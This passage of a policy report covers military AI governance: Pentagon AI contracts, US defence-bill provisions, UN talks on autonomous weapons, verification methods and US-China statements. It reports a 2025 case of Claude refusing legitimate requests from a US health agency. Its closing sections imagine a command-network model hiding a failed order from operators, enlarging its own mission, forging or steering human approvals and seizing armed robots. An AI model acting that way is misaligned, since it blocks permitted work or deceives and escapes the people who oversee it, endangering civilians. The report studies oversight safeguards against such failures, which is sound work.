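Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into both Claude and its contracts, but Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was only contractual. Both accounts can be true if Claude's training made it refuse some requests and the policy covered many uses that it would not refuse. Such refusals can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US disease-control agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

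OpenAI has more technical control over its models in use than Anthropic had. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, updating the software that polices it probably does too. The government has not accused OpenAI of this, but the appeals ruling would make the accusation easier. OpenAI's promise to keep full control of its safety software may also conflict with Trump's June memorandum, which limits companies' power to alter military AI.

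Google and xAI also won Pentagon contracts in 2025, but their terms are harder to judge from outside. Hegseth's January order applies to them too, so any limit would have to fit within "any lawful use" or be built into the model. OpenAI wrote that some other labs, which it did not name, had reduced their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist in February for limits like Anthropic's.

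### What Congress could require

Congress could set many of these limits itself, without giving any company a veto. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so a secretary could no longer drop it by signing a memo. Arms Control Today reports that under the bill, operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would need to record how it chose targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted this text, which comes largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

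In the bill, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the directive's flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did less about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills would. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would go further on nuclear weapons by banning AI from choosing their targets.

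The 2026 defence act already requires notice to Congress when officials waive the senior review of a weapon, but this helps only for weapons that need that review. If officials decide that a general-purpose model in command software is not a weapon, there is no waiver to report to Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it awards a contract. The supplier would have to show that its system is robust and that people can oversee it. It would also have to provide a standard document listing the tests, the training data, the suitable uses and the known ways the system fails. The Pentagon would learn what the supplier knows about the system and would still decide whether to buy it. Suppliers have a reason to understate the failures, so somebody else would need to repeat the tests.

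The group also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. Five seconds is so short that an operator could approve all 148 vehicles flagged in the busy district described earlier, including the 100 civilian ones, in about 12 minutes.

Incident reports might do more to reveal a misaligned model. The Senate text would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee included a similar reporting programme in its bill, along with a plan to deploy AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Another Senate bill concerns incident reports by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

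Khursheed and Turner fear that secrecy would hide early warnings, and a database that only the Pentagon can read would not change that. Congress could require the Pentagon to report classified incidents to the armed services committees within a few days and to publish a yearly count. This would not have to reveal a weakness to an enemy, because the committees already handle secrets. The committees would still depend on the Pentagon to recognise incidents and report them honestly.

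### The defence bill after the elections

None of these proposals for the 2027 defence bill is law yet. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July over total spending and the conflict with Iran rather than AI. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, said in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027.

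The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected a final bill to pass, with no vote likely before December. It did not list the AI rules among the main disputes, so negotiators may keep or drop them with little argument. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include strong AI rules.

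Democrats won both houses in November and take control on 3 January. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate armed services committee, so the rules could return quickly if this year's bill fails. His House counterpart, Adam Smith, has promised more public testimony from Pentagon officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. Congress can hold hearings without the president's approval, but a new law needs his signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By 12 November Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need up to 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence act during his first term.

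### Who outside the chain of command could stop a deployment?

Suppose a general-purpose AI model in a command network assigns targets to drones, and during an exercise it hides a failed order from its operators. The officers in charge want to keep using it because a war may be close.

Under its old arrangement with the Pentagon, Anthropic would not have known if its model hid a failed order, because it couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or even see the risk scores its own software recorded. OpenAI might notice, because it runs its own monitoring. It could complain and end the contract if the Pentagon had broken the terms, but a fault in the model might not breach them. If OpenAI switched the model off without permission, it would risk the treatment Anthropic received.

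A court could act only if somebody who knew about the problem brought a case, and even then the judges might hesitate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Government Accountability Office can investigate and recommend changes but can't order them.

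The Pentagon's operational testing office is better placed to find the fault. It is part of the department but separate from the people who develop and buy weapons, and the Senate bill would require it to check that autonomous systems work against an enemy who adapts. The administration has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds. Congress can stop a programme by refusing money or changing the law, but it would first have to learn of the danger and would then usually need months to act.

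Nobody outside the chain of command can currently both see such a fault and stop the deployment within days. Congress could change this by requiring the testing office to approve any general model before it directs weapons, and to approve it again after each new version. The office would need the power to suspend approval when it receives an incident report, and enough staff to read the reports.

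## Can states agree on international rules?

American law binds only American forces, and many other countries are building autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to develop international rules for these weapons by the end of 2028. They did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

### Twelve years of talks

The CCW has 128 member states and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. Even if each member had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be

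0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

Agreement is less likely in practice because a few military powers have repeatedly objected. At the review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to stop a majority from opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

The talks became more productive in 2024, when the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch gave the members' expert group a draft to work on. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a final text in September 2026. Support for turning the draft into law grew quickly. The peace organisation WILPF counted over 40 states in favour of negotiations when the March 2026 session began and over 70 when it ended. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported 76 by September.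 Seventy of them were CCW members, more than half of the CCW's membership.

### The decision of November 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on such a treaty, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines instead.

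Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other state supported this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. the following Saturday.

Under the compromise, a group of government experts will develop an instrument over 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The group must work by consensus. The members agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

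A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts' previous task was only to list elements of a possible instrument, so their new task is a step forward. But any member can still block the instrument, or the recommendation that it be binding.

### How many states want binding rules?

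Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced that, by its latest count, 98 states support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). They include China, France and Italy, according to dnoticias.pt's *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (2026).

The 98 probably include some states that would accept a treaty but won't insist on one. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by The Guardian, lists France among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards a mandate everybody could accept.

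The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but the resolutions are not binding. In October 2026 its disarmament committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In December 2024 a General Assembly resolution on these weapons had passed by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Support hardly changed between the two votes, but the United States and Israel joined the opponents.

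### What the proposals would ban

ICRC (2026) proposes the two bans described earlier, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects. It also proposes that all other autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are always military, such as tanks and missile launchers. This would exclude a house or pickup truck that becomes a lawful target only because soldiers are using it.

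Under these rules, a munition could still search a small, empty area for one type of tank, but it could not search for people or pickup trucks. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because predictability depends on where an army uses the weapon, as the example of the classifier in the busy district showed.

Anews reports that the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control". Supporters of the term generally mean that someone understands what the weapon will do, limits where and for how long it can attack, and can intervene. In March 2026, American delegates opposed even the words "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

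The experts' text of September 2026 uses the compromise phrase "control and human judgment" and treats both as necessary for complying with the law of war. According to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the text also describes what an autonomous weapon is and confirms that existing law applies. It lists ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, requires that people can understand a weapon's expected effects, and covers responsibility for what the weapon does. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", so the text does not require anyone to approve each attack.

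The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes. The group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war.

In den Bosch described one such problem in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties they already had, so he deleted the paragraph.

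| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | Experts' text | US preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No specific ban | No new ban |
| Weapons that users can't predict or control | Ban | Ban | Restricts systems that can't comply with the law of war | Explain how existing law applies |
| Other autonomous weapons | Attack only military objectives by nature | Meaningful human control | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect | Voluntary exchanges on good practice |
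| Legal force | Treaty | Treaty | Left open | Non-binding |

### Russia, China, India and Ukraine

Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law of war. He accepted that people should control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. Such a rule would change very little, because each army could decide what counts as compliance.

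China said at the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. Its wider position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, describes its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China as favouring a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on making them. Such a ban would let every country build the weapons and decide later whether to keep its promise not to use them.

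India called the experts' text a strong and balanced foundation, but asked for enough time to continue deliberating. It does not want rules that stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research. It also opposes a parallel set of rules outside the CCW.

Ukraine supported a new protocol or was open to one, according to Antena 3. A duty to keep people in charge of attacks would place little burden on Ukraine today, because its armed forces already intend to do so. That could change if Russian drones without pilots began to win battles.

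Singapore's delegate made the best practical case for waiting, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. Supporters of a treaty could answer that those states may never be ready to join, and that their weapons will be harder to give up in two years' time.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Countries rarely give up a useful weapon unless they can tell whether their rivals have done the same. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked this under a 1987 treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

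Inspectors cannot distinguish a supervised drone from an autonomous one by such measurements. Both may have the same motors, camera and computer, and differ only in whether the software waits for approval. An army could show inspectors 10,000 drones that wait for approval and install different software that night. The experts' definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone would count as autonomous even if its owner promised never to use that mode, but inspectors would still have to find the capability in the software.

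Reading the software may not be enough either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers can't yet explain the inner workings of a neural network well enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. States may also refuse to share their software. Turkey said on the record at the United Nations that it does not read the experts' text as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

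Battlefield evidence is patchy. A missing antenna was a useful clue in Zaporizhzhia, but if a drone has an antenna, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether anyone approved the strike.

### Limits, inspections, records and hotlines

Limits on numbers work best for large machines. Satellites could help count the 500 uncrewed combat aircraft that the US Air Force plans, but not the millions of small drones that Russia and Ukraine keep in sheds and vans. Limits on types could rely on physical features such as range or warhead size, which are easier to inspect than software. However, a workshop can turn a civilian drone into a weapon.

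Inspectors could check a random sample of drones instead of every one. If 5% of a large stock carried banned software, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one drone with it, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of each sampled drone's software with that of an approved version, without reading the code. But somebody would first have to examine the approved version, and inspectors would need to return after every update, perhaps every few weeks in wartime.

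After an attack, records of human approval could show what happened. The control system would store who approved each target, when, and what they saw. A government could give an international body a digital fingerprint of each day's records, so that it could detect later changes, and reveal the records only during an investigation. If an officer had approved 148 targets in five minutes, or about one every two seconds, the times would show that he could hardly have looked at them. However, a government could leave some attacks out of the records, and an intruder who held the officer's key could produce false approvals.

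Hotlines can work without inspections. If a drone fired on a foreign ship because of a software fault, the drone's government could call the other government, admit the fault and say that it was grounding its other drones. The other government might not believe this, and the call would come too late to stop two fleets that react to each other every five seconds. But it could still prevent the clash from becoming a war over the next few hours.

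Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and describe confidence-building measures as another Cold War tool. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges is one such measure. Governments could learn from these exchanges which kinds of failure to expect, but each government would choose what to disclose.

### Landmines, lasers and nuclear weapons

Campaigners often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Its supporters were tired of the CCW's consensus rule, so they wrote the treaty outside it in little more than a year. Other states did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty can do some good without the great powers: the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

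The landmine ban has held up less well near Russia. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and Ukraine said it would suspend its obligations. These governments feared invasion more than criticism. Autonomous drones may be more useful to them than landmines, so a ban on these drones would be at least as hard to maintain.

Blinding lasers are a more encouraging case, because CCW members banned them in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Major powers, including Russia and China, accepted the ban, and the United States joined later. But the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, so they gave up very little. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be similar if it let armies keep autonomous weapons that target tanks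 and missiles. Armies would give up more, though, since much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry.

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can agree on limits if both gain from them and each can check on the other. Fujimoto and Benz say AI is harder to limit because private companies lead its development, it needs less visible infrastructure, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Anna Hehir, of the Future of Life Institute, adds that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. Even nuclear limits do not always last. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

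Hehir's point matters less for very large fleets, which few countries can afford. An agreement among those countries could limit the fleets most useful for a takeover, but it would do little to stop an armed group from building a few dozen drones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest commitment between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published summaries saying that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These summaries are statements of policy, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's compliance. The commitment does not cover conventional weapons, or AI that advises the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

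After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could serve as the hotline described above if both countries use it to report military accidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

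| Meeting | What a government put in writing or announced | What officials only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Summit, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, in the American announcement | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always under human control", in China's account | People take part in every military decision made with AI |

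That same week in Geneva, American delegates said that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the United States still would not accept a binding treaty, according to Antena 3. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments could easily put the promise in writing. Until they do, "involved" could mean anything from approving every strike to only switching the system on.

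### Would these rules stop an AI or a coup?

Most of the Geneva proposals aim to protect civilians in war. Some would also, often unintentionally, make armed robots less useful to a misaligned AI or a president planning a coup.

The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably help most. Anyone who wants to control a population with machines needs ones that can act against people, and a robot that recognises only tanks can't clear a parliament. If armies never bought machines that pick out people, nobody could seize a fleet of them. However, the ban would not remove piloted drones, and a general-purpose AI model in the command software could replace the pilots and direct the drones at people.

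The CCW's members have extended it to civil wars but not to riots and similar disturbances, and a coup might be no more violent than those. The experts narrowed their text to the law of war, so it might not cover a coup either. Human Rights Watch reports that the General Assembly's 2025 meeting also discussed police use of autonomous weapons, so a treaty written there could cover peacetime. A president staging a coup would not obey a treaty, but he could use only the robots the state had already bought, and a treaty could have limited those.

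The most relevant gap for misaligned AI is the lack of limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. France wants such limits and listed them among the points needing more work in September. They would prevent a planning model from enlarging its search area or adding new types of target. The phrases about predictability and traceability that the group cut would have helped too, because investigators need records to tell a software fault from deliberate deception.

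| Measure | Misaligned AI in the command software | Coup by a commander |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Leaves it fewer machines to use against people | Helps if it also covers peacetime and the police |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Little help if the AI controls the target list | Little help |
| Human control of attacks | Helps if the AI can't forge or steer the approvals | Helps if the people in control can refuse |
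| Ban on systems changing their own missions | Helps if separate software enforces it | No help, because the commander sets the mission |
| Limits on the number of armed robots | Reduce what it could seize | Reduce what he could use |
| Incident channel between governments | May give early warning | No help |

None of the main proposals would specifically bar general-purpose models from military command. The experts' definition covers combinations of components, so a model that assigned targets to drones might count as part of an autonomous weapon. But a government could call the model a planning tool and say that an officer makes the decisions.

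A rule on general models might be easier to keep than a ban on drones, because no government wants an AI to turn its army against it. Each government would gain something from keeping the rule even if its rivals cheated. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons probably succeeded for a similar reason, since both presidents already wanted to decide for themselves whether to use those weapons. But if a rival's AI commanders began to win, a government might break the rule despite the danger. A way for governments to check that their rivals were keeping the rule might prevent this.
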